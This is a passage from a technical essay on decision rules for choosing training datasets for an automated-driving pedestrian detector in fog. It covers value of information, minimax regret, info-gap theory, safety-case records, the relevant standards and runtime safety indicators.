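Adding generated clips helped with both 2,000 and 20,000 real clips, but increasing the number of real clips from 2,000 to 20,000 helped far more. With six cameras and 2,000 real clips, however, adding 2,000 generated clips lowered the score in fog from 32.0 to 31.7. For detecting lane markings in fog, generated clips improved the score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000. Simple image filters that imitate bad weather achieved about half of the 9.4% gain.

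The two studies probably differ partly because NVIDIA's detectors were also trained on real clips from the same source as the test clips. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), which covers recognizing industrial parts, adding just five real images to the synthetic training data closed most of the gap. Parts in a factory vary much less than pedestrians in fog, so five images would not be enough on a road. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) likewise concludes that synthetic data complement real data rather than replace them, and that they help less once a detector already does the real task well.

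Other findings favour dataset B. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare driving scenarios worked better than adding random ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) cites evidence that real images retrieved from existing collections can be better for training than synthetic ones.

A team that relied on synthetic fog alone would therefore have little reason to put the probability of transfer above 64%, and could defend a figure below 50%. The evidence also suggests a fourth option, combining a modest number of real fog images with many synthetic ones. The team should add it to the table, because the calculation compares only the options listed there.

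### What it is worth to know more

Before choosing a dataset, the team could test whether synthetic fog data transfers to real fog, or count how often its vehicles meet pedestrians in fog. Value of information analysis estimates how much harm this knowledge would avoid. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to work by Raiffa and Howard in the 1960s and uses it to decide whether smart meters and other measurements are worth their cost.

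The value of perfect information is the expected harm of the best choice made now, minus the expected harm if the team first learns the true state:

$$\min_a \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(a,\theta)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\min_a H(a,\theta)\big]$$

Without more information, the team chooses B and expects 12,460 misses per million. If it learns that synthetic fog transfers, it switches to C and expects 11,143. If it learns that synthetic fog does not transfer, it stays with B and still expects 12,460. The average of these two outcomes is 11,801, so learning whether synthetic fog transfers before choosing reduces expected misses by about 658 per million.

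Suppose the team instead learns how common fog is. If fog is rare, it switches to A and expects 10,390 misses. If fog is common, it stays with B and expects 13,780. The average is 12,085, so this knowledge reduces expected misses by about 375. If the two investigations cost the same, the transfer test is the better use of the budget.

Knowing both facts would save an average of 846 misses per million, which is less than the sum of their separate values, 658 and 375. After the transfer test, a fog count would save only a further 187 on average, so it might no longer justify its cost.

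Which of the two investigations should come first depends on the probability of transfer. Below 64%, knowing whether transfer happens is worth 1,317 misses multiplied by that probability. At 30%, this is 395 misses, about the same as the fog count, and below 28% the fog count is worth more. The transfer test is worth most, about 845 misses, at 64%, where the team is undecided between B and C. At 90%, the team would choose C without the test, and the test is worth only 236 misses.

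To decide whether any investigation is worth doing, the team has to weigh the misses it would avoid against its cost and the delay it would cause. Over 10 million encounters, the transfer test would avoid about 6,600 misses on average. If one miss in 1,000 led to an injury, the test would prevent six or seven injuries. The team has to supply that injury rate, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing an injury.

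### Tests that can be wrong

As Langtry and colleagues explain, the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any real test. Suppose a transfer test gives a positive result with probability $s$ if synthetic fog transfers and with probability $f$ if it does not. The team chooses C after a positive result and B after a negative one. A correct positive result saves 1,317 misses per million, while a false one costs 2,358. With even odds on transfer, the value of the test is

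$$\tfrac12\,(1{,}317\,s) - \tfrac12\,(2{,}358\,f) \;\approx\; 658\,s - 1{,}179\,f$$

If this is negative, the team should ignore the result and choose B, so the test is worth nothing. A false positive rate of 20% would remove more than a third of the value of an otherwise perfect test.

In the example, a small test is enough. The team trains a detector on C and tries it on 20 pedestrians, each in a separate real fog scene. The detector passes if it misses four or fewer. A detector with a 10% miss rate has a 96% chance of passing, and one with a 45% miss rate has a 2% chance. The test is therefore worth about 608 of the possible 658.

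The test on twenty pedestrians works so well because the example assumes that the miss rate is one of two widely separated values. A real detector trained on C could have any miss rate in fog, and C is better than B if that rate is below about 22.5%. Testing on twenty pedestrians cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 25%, but a wrong choice that close to the boundary does little harm. If the true rate is 25%, choosing C instead of B causes about 260 more misses per million.

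Often the possible improvement is smaller and harder to detect. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this situation that trains one model on real data alone and another on real and synthetic data together, then compares them on batches of new real samples until the evidence is strong enough. The test limits false positives to a chosen rate, 10% in the paper's experiments, assuming that useless synthetic data are equally likely to help or harm on any one sample. Synthetic fog that makes a detector worse on average would violate this assumption.

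In one experiment, the models predicted the strength of radio signals across a city, and Tao and colleagues tested 196 synthetic datasets. The last column below shows what a transfer test with the same error rates would be worth in the fog example:

| Real samples used | Useful datasets accepted | Useless datasets accepted | Value in the fog example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 1.4% | 288 |
| Continuing, up to 400 | 51% | 9.6% | 224 |

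Continuing the test found a few more useful datasets, but it also produced more false positives, which in the fog example do more harm than missed opportunities. A false positive limit of 10% is a convention, and a team can instead set the limit based on the harms involved in its own decision.

The fog count can also be wrong. If the team recorded 500 independent encounters and treated fog as rare if at most two were foggy, the count would be worth about 364 of the possible 375. But fog lasts whole mornings and clusters in particular seasons, so 500 encounters from one dry month would show very little about how common it is. The team would need records from much of a year, and the delay could make the count far more expensive than the transfer test.

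### Who decides what counts as harm

So far, every miss has counted equally. A driver may see a pedestrian whom the system misses in clear weather, but is less likely to do so in fog. On the other hand, cars may travel more slowly in fog. The team can represent such differences with a weight $w$, the harm of a miss in fog relative to a miss in clear weather. Averaged over the two fog shares, and with even odds on transfer, the expected harm per million encounters is:

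| Dataset | Expected harm | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9,895 + 4,200 $w$ | $w$ is below 0.15 |
| C | 10,093 + 2,888 $w$ | $w$ is between 0.15 and 0.6 |
| B | 10,885 + 1,575 $w$ | $w$ is above 0.6 |

B is therefore the better choice unless a miss in fog does less than 60% of the harm of a miss in clear weather.

The weight also affects which information is worth collecting. If a miss in fog is five times as harmful as a miss in clear weather, C is better than B only if it is more than 81% likely to transfer. The value of learning whether C transfers rises to the equivalent of 1,708 clear-weather misses per million, while the value of learning the fog share falls to 87. A is no longer the best choice even if fog is rare, so learning the fog share would rarely improve the decision by much.

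The comparison should also weight false alarms. B leads to about 520 fewer misses per million encounters than C. If 20 false alarms count as much as one miss, as before, B would lose this advantage once it caused about 10,400 more false alarms than C per million encounters, or roughly one more per 100.

The developer should not set these weights alone. In the example from Mahmood and colleagues, the designer sets the penalty for missing the target, which represents the company's lost profit. In a safety case, pedestrians bear most of the harm but have no part in the decision. Field and Darling keep the losses separate from model training so that the people who set them need not be experts in machine learning. Safety engineers can then propose the weights and justify them with injury data, and the assessor can challenge them. They should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results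 for each dataset. Otherwise, a developer wanting to avoid the cost of collecting real fog images could justify C by setting $w$ at 0.5.

The dataset with the least expected harm may still be unacceptable. If the safety case allows a miss rate of at most 10% in fog, B fails because its rate is 15%. The team then has to collect more fog images or exclude fog from the permitted conditions. If the team excludes fog, and the vehicle reliably recognises fog and stops using the function, only the clear-weather miss rates matter and A becomes the best choice.

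## Choosing between datasets when probabilities cannot be agreed

To minimise expected harm, a team needs a probability for every state of the world. In the fog example, the team must estimate how likely it is that fog is common and that training on synthetic fog transfers to real fog. If a developer and an assessor cannot agree on these probabilities, they can still compare the datasets using rules that need no probabilities or only a range of them.

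The table gives the misses per million encounters in the four possible states. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how many more misses a dataset causes than the best dataset for that state.

| State | A (ordinary driving) | B (real fog) | C (synthetic fog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% fog, transfer | 10,390 (100) | 11,139 (849) | 10,290 (0) |
| 0.1% fog, no transfer | 10,390 (0) | 11,139 (749) | 10,640 (250) |
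| 2% fog, transfer | 17,800 (5,804) | 13,780 (1,784) | 11,996 (0) |
| 2% fog, no transfer | 17,800 (4,020) | 13,780 (0) | 18,996 (5,216) |
| Largest | 17,800 (5,804) | 13,780 (1,784) | 18,996 (5,216) |

### Minimax regret

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, sets out the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_\theta \Big[H(a,\theta) - \min_{a'} H(a',\theta)\Big]$$

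The largest regrets are 5,804 for A, 1,784 for B and 5,216 for C, so the team builds B. In the state where each dataset compares worst with the best one, A causes 48% more misses, B 15% more and C 38% more.

Savage thought people might accept the minimax regret rule when the largest regret of the chosen option is small compared with the regret they would risk by choosing another. Someone who doubts their own probabilities would still know how far the chosen option could fall short of the best one.

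The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds dataset D, which consists entirely of synthetic images. If these transfer, D misses 0.7% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog. If they do not, it misses 2% and 45%. The largest regrets become:

| Options listed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5,804 | 1,784 | 5,216 | – |
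| A, B, C and D | 9,940 | 5,920 | 5,216 | 14,820 |

The team would now build C, although D is the worst of the four by this measure and B and C have not changed. Savage compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken. He accepts that the rule cannot identify the best option and defends it only as a rule of thumb.

A developer who prefers C could exploit this by listing a hopeless option. The parties should therefore settle the list before anyone calculates regrets, and remove every option that would be unacceptable in the safety case. D can cause 28,600 misses per million, so a limit on total misses would probably exclude it.

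### The worst case

The older worst-case rule, which Abraham Wald set out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), compares the harm itself instead of the regret. The largest numbers of misses are 17,800 for A, 13,780 for B and 18,996 for C, so the team again builds B. Adding D would not change this choice.

However, the worst-case rule can stop useful evidence from affecting a decision. Savage gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit, using a sound ladder gains 1, and using a defective one loses 10. Under the worst-case rule, a person replaces the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound, because a test could always be wrong.

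The same thing happens with the transfer test on 20 pedestrians. C has a 96% chance of passing if synthetic fog transfers and a 2% chance if it does not. Suppose the team plans to build C after a pass and B after a failure. If fog is common and synthetic fog does not transfer, this plan causes about 100 more misses on average than always building B, so the worst-case rule favours B even after a pass. The plan lowers the largest regret from 1,784 to about 740, so under minimax regret the team would follow the test.

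Both rules give an implausible state as much weight as a likely one. If a labelling fault ruined B's fog images and raised its miss rate in fog to 60%, B would cause 22,780 misses with 2% fog. Including this possibility in the analysis would make the team switch to A under the worst-case rule and to C under minimax regret, even if the chance of such a fault were one in a million. Savage's example is an even-money bet that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, one would toss a coin to choose a side, although almost anyone at the time would have bet against the change.

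The parties therefore have to agree on which states are plausible enough to include. That is already a rough judgement of probability.

### Ranges of probabilities

Suppose both parties accept even odds on the two fog shares, but the developer puts the chance of transfer at 90% and the assessor at 30%. Whatever the chance of transfer, A leads to 14,095 misses on average and B to 12,460, so they can reject A without settling their disagreement. C leads to an average of 11,511 misses at the developer's figure and 13,716 at the assessor's. If they judge each dataset by its highest expected harm over this range, they choose B. If the assessor's figure were 70%, C would lead to at most 12,246 misses on average, and both would prefer it. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly takes the least favourable prior for a failure rate.

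Savage also describes a regret rule for groups. Each person calculates how much worse each option is than the one they think best, and the group chooses the option whose largest difference is smallest. The largest difference is 949 for B (the developer's) and 1,256 for C (the assessor's), so the group builds B.

Savage calls this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion doesn't affect the result. People might also lie to influence the result. If the developer claimed to be certain of transfer, the difference for B would rise to 1,317 and the group would build C.

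The parties can also use a range of operational profiles. Let $\lambda_g$ be the share of situation $g$ in real use and $L_g$ the harm rate there. The worst case over a set $\Lambda$ of profiles is

$$\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g L_g$$

If $\Lambda$ contains every possible mix, the maximum falls on the single worst situation, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains. The team would then compare the datasets as if every encounter happened in fog, which makes little sense for a car that rarely drives in fog.

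A narrower set is more useful. Misses rise steadily with the fog share, so the worst profile is always the one with the most fog. To compare A and B, the parties only need to agree whether the highest plausible fog share is above the break-even of about 0.4%. If it is, B has the better worst case.

Evidence that narrows the range of possible probabilities can lead to a worse choice. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) compares an option that always pays 2/3 with a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise nothing. If the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, minimax regret favours the fixed payment. If data narrow the range to between 0.6 and 1, it favours the gamble. But if the true probability is 0.62, the fixed payment is still the better choice.

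### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap theory starts from a requirement and asks how wrong the estimates can be before an option fails it. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at that institute, developed it from work on mechanical reliability. An analysis needs a model of the system, a model of the uncertainty and a performance goal, as *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) sets out. The robustness of option $a$ is

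$$\hat\alpha(a) = \max\{\alpha \geq 0 : H(a,u) \leq H_{\max} \text{ for all } u \in U(\alpha,\hat u)\}$$

Here $\hat u$ is the best estimate of the uncertain quantities, and $U(\alpha,\hat u)$ contains all values within a distance $\alpha$ of $\hat u$. The team prefers the option with the largest $\hat\alpha$.

Suppose the safety case allows at most 14,000 misses per million. The highest fog share at which each dataset meets this limit is:

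| Dataset | Highest fog share |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0% |
| B | 2.2% |
| C, if it transfers | 4.2% |
| C, if it does not | 0.9% |

B meets the limit at every fog share where A does, so it is at least as likely as A to meet it, whatever the probabilities of different fog shares. Ben-Haim (2012) notes more generally that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets. This reasoning cannot be used to choose between B and C, because C does better than B in one case and worse in the other.

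The ranking also depends on the limit. If the safety case allowed only 11,200 misses, A would meet the limit up to 0.31% fog and B only up to 0.14%. The team should therefore set the limit before it sees the results.

Sniedovich, a persistent critic whose objections appear in Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, argues that the method only explores the surroundings of an estimate that may be badly wrong. For example, suppose the estimated fog share is 0.5%, and both the true share and each dataset's miss rate in fog may exceed their estimates by the same percentage. The datasets can then tolerate the following errors:

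| Dataset | Estimated miss rate in fog | Largest tolerable error in both estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 43% |
| B | 15% | 104% |
| C, if the team assumes transfer | 10% | 181% |
| C, if the team assumes no transfer | 45% | 31% |

The team would build C if it started by assuming transfer, and B otherwise, so the choice still depends on the disputed question. In an FAQ, Technion (2015) accepts that changing the best guess usually changes the decision.

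Info-gap theory and the worst-case rule can also lead to the same choice, despite their different starting points. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) shows this for a fixed distance from the estimate, with the worst case taken over a set of probabilities.

### Searching for futures in which a dataset fails

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), describe methods for policies with consequences over many decades. Researchers at RAND, the US research institute, developed these into robust decision making. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as testing strategies against a very large number of plausible futures to find the scenarios that matter for the decision. For the fog example, the team would take four steps:

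1. Choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as a fog share of 0 to 3% and a miss rate in fog of 10% to 45% for C.
2. Calculate the misses for every dataset in thousands of combinations.
3. Describe the conditions in which each dataset exceeds 14,000 misses.
4. Change the options to deal with those conditions, then repeat the analysis.

A fails when fog exceeds 1.0% of encounters, and B when it exceeds 2.2%. C fails if it misses more than about 20% of pedestrians in fog when fog makes up 2% of encounters, or more than 39% when fog makes up 1%. These conditions are more informative than a single choice between transfer and no transfer.

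If the combinations are spread evenly over both ranges, A fails in 66% of them, B in 28% and C in 44%. These percentages are not probabilities and mostly reflect the ranges that the team chose. With fog shares from 0 to 1% instead, A and B never fail and C fails in about 1% of combinations. A safety case should therefore report the conditions for failure.

In the last step, the team might notice that B fails only when fog is very common and add more real fog images. If the new images lower B's miss rate in fog from 15% to 10%, B meets the limit up to 3.4% fog and its largest regret falls from 1,784 to 799. The team must then decide whether this improvement is worth the cost of the images. It could also postpone the purchase until there is evidence that fog is common. Lempert (2015) likewise recommends strategies that change as new information arrives.

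In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves apply this approach to the release of driverless cars. They compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might be introduced, adopted and improved. They found that releasing the cars when they are slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Part of this benefit comes from the cars improving faster once they are on the road. The benefit would be smaller if early crashes led the public to reject the cars, or if developers learned little from the extra driving.

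More computation cannot reveal a condition missing from the model. Suppose the team removed snow images to make room for B's fog images, and B's miss rate for pedestrians in snow is therefore 25 percentage points higher than A's. If 2% of encounters happen in snow, this adds 5,000 misses per million encounters, more than B's advantage of 4,020 over A when fog is common. None of the methods above would detect this, because the table does not include snow. Worst-case training has the same limit because, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains, it protects only against mixtures of the situations in the training data.

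### Regret in dataset design

These methods come mainly from statistics, engineering and public policy, but researchers have begun to use regret to choose the mix of training data. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such methods for language models, and *HAR-DoReMi* (2025) uses one to combine recordings from motion sensors.

The closest case to the fog example is a study of robots that handle objects. In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) had to decide how much weight to give each of seven domains, such as stacking cups and opening doors, in a set of 9,500 recorded demonstrations. They first trained a small reference model with equal weights. They then trained a second small model while shifting weight towards the domains in which it was furthest behind the reference model, and used the resulting weights to train a larger model. For comparison, they also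 tried the worst-case rule, which shifts weight towards the domains with the highest absolute error.

| Rule for weighting the domains | Average success rate | Success rate in the weakest domain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Worst case | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Worst regret | 76.2% | 68.5% |

The worst-case rule did less well because it gave most weight to domains with noisy demonstrations, where no model could do much better. Similarly, for a pedestrian detector, it would keep adding images of fog so dense that no pedestrian is visible, even if those images did not improve the detector.

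The regret rule improved results in all five domains that Sima and colleagues report separately, but the overall averages imply that mean success in the other two fell from about 80% to 75%. Anyone using the rule in a safety case would need to check that success did not fall in any critical situation.

Sima and colleagues also minimise only an approximation of Savage's regret, because they compare each model with the reference instead of with the best achievable result. If the reference performs badly in some domain, a new model can do equally badly there without showing any regret. They acknowledge that the method needs a competent reference. A detector trained on very little fog would be a poor reference.

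*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that one existing method therefore discards a fraction of the examples with the highest error. In a driving dataset, these examples could be mislabelled images or rare and dangerous scenes, so someone has to look at them before discarding them.

Minimax methods can also help decide where to collect data on a limited budget. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example in which researchers have \$1,000 to estimate average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. A measurement costs \$2 at a rural clinic whose patients match the state, and \$1 at an urban clinic where 80% are active. The best plan is to take 424 rural and 152 urban measurements and reweight the results.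 By the paper's formula, this is as informative as about 529 measurements from a representative sample, compared with 500 if the researchers use only the rural clinic.

This method assumes that the planners know the share of each group. Harding and colleagues show that a small relative error $\varepsilon$ in the shares makes the result worse by a factor of at most about $1+6\varepsilon$, so a 5% error makes it at most about 30% worse. In the fog example, the two possible shares differ by a factor of 20, so this guarantee does not help.

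### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can reply that these rules do not avoid probabilities, because every sensible choice implies some weighting of the states. With even odds on the fog share, choosing B over C means acting as if the chance of transfer were below 64%.

Minimax regret can imply strange beliefs. Savage's version allows the team to choose at random. Building B with a 75% chance and C with a 25% chance reduces the largest expected regret from 1,784 to 1,329. The weighting behind this result treats fog as certain to be common and gives synthetic fog a 75% chance of transferring, beliefs that neither party expressed. In a preface written in 1971, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued that careful analysis leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

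However, an implied weighting need not be anybody's belief. The choice of B over C is consistent with any chance of transfer from 0 to 64%, so the parties only have to agree that the chance lies in that range. Stating a single figure would suggest knowledge they do not have. Savage himself accepted that many judgements of personal probability are vague.

Implied weightings are still a useful check on the other rules. In the labelling example, the team switched from B to A under the worst-case rule because of a possible fault. With even odds on the fog share, A has the lower expected harm only if the chance of that fault is above about 35%. If nobody would defend a probability that high, the team should keep B.

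Evidence can also make a disagreement irrelevant to a decision. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a proposal, and Paul is certain that 45% did. They must bet jointly on which side won. A random sample of 1,001 ballots will not change either's mind, but if they agree to bet on the side with the majority in the sample, each sees only a 0.08% risk of losing.

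The developer and the assessor could use the transfer test on 20 pedestrians in the same way. With even odds on the fog share, anyone who puts the chance of transfer between about 4% and 97% expects fewer misses from following the test than from choosing B or C without it. The developer's 90% and the assessor's 30% are both within this range. They would still have to agree on the pass mark and on whether the 20 fog scenes are typical of the fog the vehicle will meet.

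## Recording the choice and revising it in operation

After agreeing on dataset B, the developer and the assessor must record the choice in the safety case so that someone who wasn't involved can check it. Engineers already keep such records for other choices. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies a car-industry document on AI safety to the stop-sign detector from the earlier sections, and calls for a log of each decision about the model with the reason for it. A dataset record also needs to state when the reason would no longer hold, because the team will know quantities such as the fog share much better after a year of operation.

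### A sample entry for dataset B

The entry below assumes that the safety case allows 14,000 misses per million encounters and that, after training on B, the team measured the expected 15% miss rate on 400 separate fog scenes.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Trained on B, the detector misses at most 14,000 pedestrians per million encounters on roads where fog makes up at most 1.8% of encounters |
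| Rejected options | A exceeds the limit above 1.0% fog. C exceeds it above 0.9% if synthetic fog does not transfer, and the parties put the chance of transfer at 90% and 30% |
| Assumptions | Fog share from 0.1% to 2%. Miss rate of 1.1% in clear weather and 15% in fog (at most 18% with 95% confidence) |
| Decision rule | Minimax regret, agreed before the comparison. Largest regrets: B about 1,800, C about 5,200, A about 5,800 |
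| Remaining doubts | Fog shares between 1.8% and 2%. Fog denser than in the 400 scenes. Snow, which the comparison left out |
| Reopen if | Among 10,000 randomly chosen encounters, more than 180 or fewer than 40 are foggy. Also if the camera changes, or new tests settle whether synthetic fog transfers |

The comparison of datasets gave 2.2% as the highest fog share at which B meets the limit, but the record has to use 1.8% because B's true miss rate in fog could be 18% instead of 15%. If the fog share falls below the lower trigger of 0.4%, A would cause fewer misses than B, but B would still meet the limit, so the team can wait until the next planned retraining.

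A trigger can also fail to go off. If the true fog share is 2.2%, the probability that a sample of 10,000 independent encounters contains more than 180 foggy ones is above 99%. But fog tends to last all morning. If the sample consists of 500 mornings with 20 encounters each, and each morning is either all foggy or all clear, the probability falls to about 66%. The team should therefore spread the sample over as many days and places as possible.

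Foggy encounters should be identified by human review or from weather records, and the sample should include pedestrians the detector missed. The detector misses pedestrians more often in fog, so if 2.1% of all encounters were in fog, the share among detected pedestrians would be 1.8%.

### Handling the gaps that remain

The entry admits a gap. The parties think that fog could make up 2% of encounters, but the claim stops at 1.8%. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the University of York, uses the term assurance deficit for a gap in knowledge about a system and its behaviour. It accepts that every system has some, and lists four ways to handle them. In the fog example, these are:

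- Change the design. Adding real fog images until the miss rate in fog falls to 10% would let the detector meet the limit up to 3.4% fog.
- Restrict use. The vehicle could switch the function off in fog.
- Gather evidence. If the miss rate were still 15% after about 2,900 fog scenes, the claim would extend to 2% fog. A year's count of fog on the intended roads might close the gap for less money.
- Accept the gap with reasons. In the worst combination, 2% fog and an 18% miss rate, the detector would miss 14,380 people per million, about 3% over the limit. Whoever set the limit would have to agree to this, since the developer cannot relax it alone.

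The York guidance also suggests starting with a restriction and easing it as the team learns more from operation. However, a function that is switched off in fog produces no results for those conditions. One remedy is shadow mode, in which the detector runs during normal driving without controlling the vehicle.

A restriction also depends on the vehicle recognising fog. The National Academies point out that a system may rely on error-prone sensing to check whether it is inside its permitted conditions. If the vehicle recognises 90% of foggy encounters, a fog share of 2% falls to 0.2%. The missed cases may also be unusual kinds of fog, so B's average miss rate may not apply to them.

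### What the standards ask for in late 2026

No current standard for road vehicles specifies which dataset the team should build. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the specification or performance falls short, as when a working detector misses someone in fog. ISO was still drafting a new edition in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 but has abandoned both of the revision projects listed so far. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* describes a companion project that began in June 2026.

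The third edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision.

| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | An argument that shortfalls in specification or performance create no unreasonable risk | Which evidence is enough for a particular function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A defined process for creating and maintaining datasets, a safety analysis of their gaps, countermeasures, and a link from each data requirement to a safety requirement | How many images, in what mix, and with what remaining uncertainty |
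| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers prescribed topics, with valid evidence for its claims and measurements that check them in operation | The argument itself and the thresholds for those measurements |

Slides from Critical Systems Labs quote ISO/PAS 8800 as stating that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would achieve an acceptably low risk. The standard instead offers principles for an argument specific to each project. An assessor could therefore reject the entry for B if the team had not analysed the lack of fog images or linked its fog requirement to a safety requirement, but could not look up in the standard whether a 15% miss rate is acceptable or whether minimax regret is the right decision rule.

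A team still needs judgement after it has followed the process. Hawkins wants the stop-sign detector to be at least as capable in fog as a competent human driver. The chosen model keeps its required score of 0.90 up to level 0.5 on an artificial haze scale. Someone still has to decide what visibility in metres that haze level corresponds to, and how well a driver would see a sign at that visibility.

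Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, found that EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use it. They expect the rail industry to adapt methods used for cars and aircraft.

Aviation is further along. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. A 2025 presentation of the standard gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA, the European aviation regulator, is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

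### A driverless train as a practical case

The German project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train that must detect obstacles on the track. The project started from a list of 22 ways AI can undermine safety, such as through wrong labels or unrepresentative data (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*). For each relevant concern, engineers wrote checkable requirements, chose a method for producing the evidence, and set a threshold where possible.

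The thresholds often came from expert judgement, because nobody could calculate how much a given weakness in the data affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set them together.

The project found suitable methods for most of the concerns, including label errors and unrepresentative data. The exceptions matter most for the fog example:

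| Concern | Outcome in safe.trAIn |
|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | The project could not show that it had dealt with this, and Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had |
| Unreliable behaviour in rare, difficult cases | The project could not show that it had dealt with this |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Changes in the data during operation | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

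The first row supports rejecting C, which depends on closing a gap that a well-funded project with railway and AI expertise could not close. The last two rows show that a safety case can cover many concerns and still lack the figures and triggers that the entry for B contains.

The project excluded a further concern, that the meaning of the task might change over time, on the grounds that people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is reasonable for people, but new kinds of object can appear on the tracks, as electric scooters have on roads. A record should list such an exclusion as an assumption, along with the observation that would invalidate it.

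The numerical target was less demanding than the rest of the argument. According to Thomas and Conrad, the project considered 1% an appropriate probability of failing to respond to an obstacle. A team could support that figure with 95% confidence by testing 299 independent obstacles without a miss. The choice of target is harder to defend. Simple assumptions about human error, with a rate of about one error per 1,000 hours, lead to a much stricter target. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which would support a looser target.

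Thomas and Conrad recommend writing the safety case during development and using its uncertainties to decide what to build and test. For an image dataset, this means drafting the record before collection begins, when developers can still request different images if they have doubts about fog.

### Updating the argument while the system runs

After release, a team can attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. This is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. UL 4600 introduced the idea for autonomous vehicles. The fog count in the entry for B is a simple example.

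Herd and Heinemann use such an indicator to update a subjective-logic opinion about a detector of traffic cones. Their argument before operation rests on the test already described, in which the detector found 95.7% of 2,440 cones. During operation, the update takes four steps:

1. For each video frame, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed.
2. If the share is at least half, the frame counts as a violation. Otherwise it counts as a success.
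3. After ten frames, the monitor turns the counts into an opinion with belief, disbelief and uncertainty.
4. The method adds these counts to the evidence for the claim, then moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the new opinion.

Let $b^+$, $d^+$ and $u^+$ be the claim's opinion after adding the counts, and $d_w$ the disbelief from the ten frames. If the shift in the last step is directly proportional, the result is

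$$b' = b^+(1-d_w), \qquad d' = d^+ + b^+ d_w, \qquad u' = u^+$$

Ten frames with one violation give $d_w = 1/12$. Starting from the original test counts, this lowers belief in the claim from 0.956 to 0.876, whereas ordinary counting would leave it at 0.956. The one violation lowers belief as much as about 195 extra misses would, and restoring the earlier belief takes about 4,400 frames without a violation.

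Herd and Heinemann intend this asymmetry because they regard a violation as a warning that needs a prompt response, and a period without violations as weak evidence that should build up slowly. They tested the method on construction sites in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief dropped at once and recovered slowly. Repeated violations in one scenario turned uncertainty into disbelief, while a stretch without violations raised belief. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive because it supplied too few frames.

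These results show that the rule reacts as intended, but the belief it produces does not estimate how often the detector fails. Under the formula above, one violation in every 1,000 frames would reduce belief to about 1% after a million frames.

The monitor can also be too lenient. It counts a frame without cones as a success, so an hour on a motorway with no cones increases confidence in cone detection. A detector that missed two of every five cones in each frame would never cause a violation, although its recall would be only 60%.

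The method is therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to checking an acceptance criterion. To check the criterion, the team should keep ordinary counts of detected and missed objects for each situation, as CUBICS does. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop persists, and recording each response for auditors. They also suggest increasing the uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, so that an old result does not support a claim indefinitely.

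### What operation does not reveal

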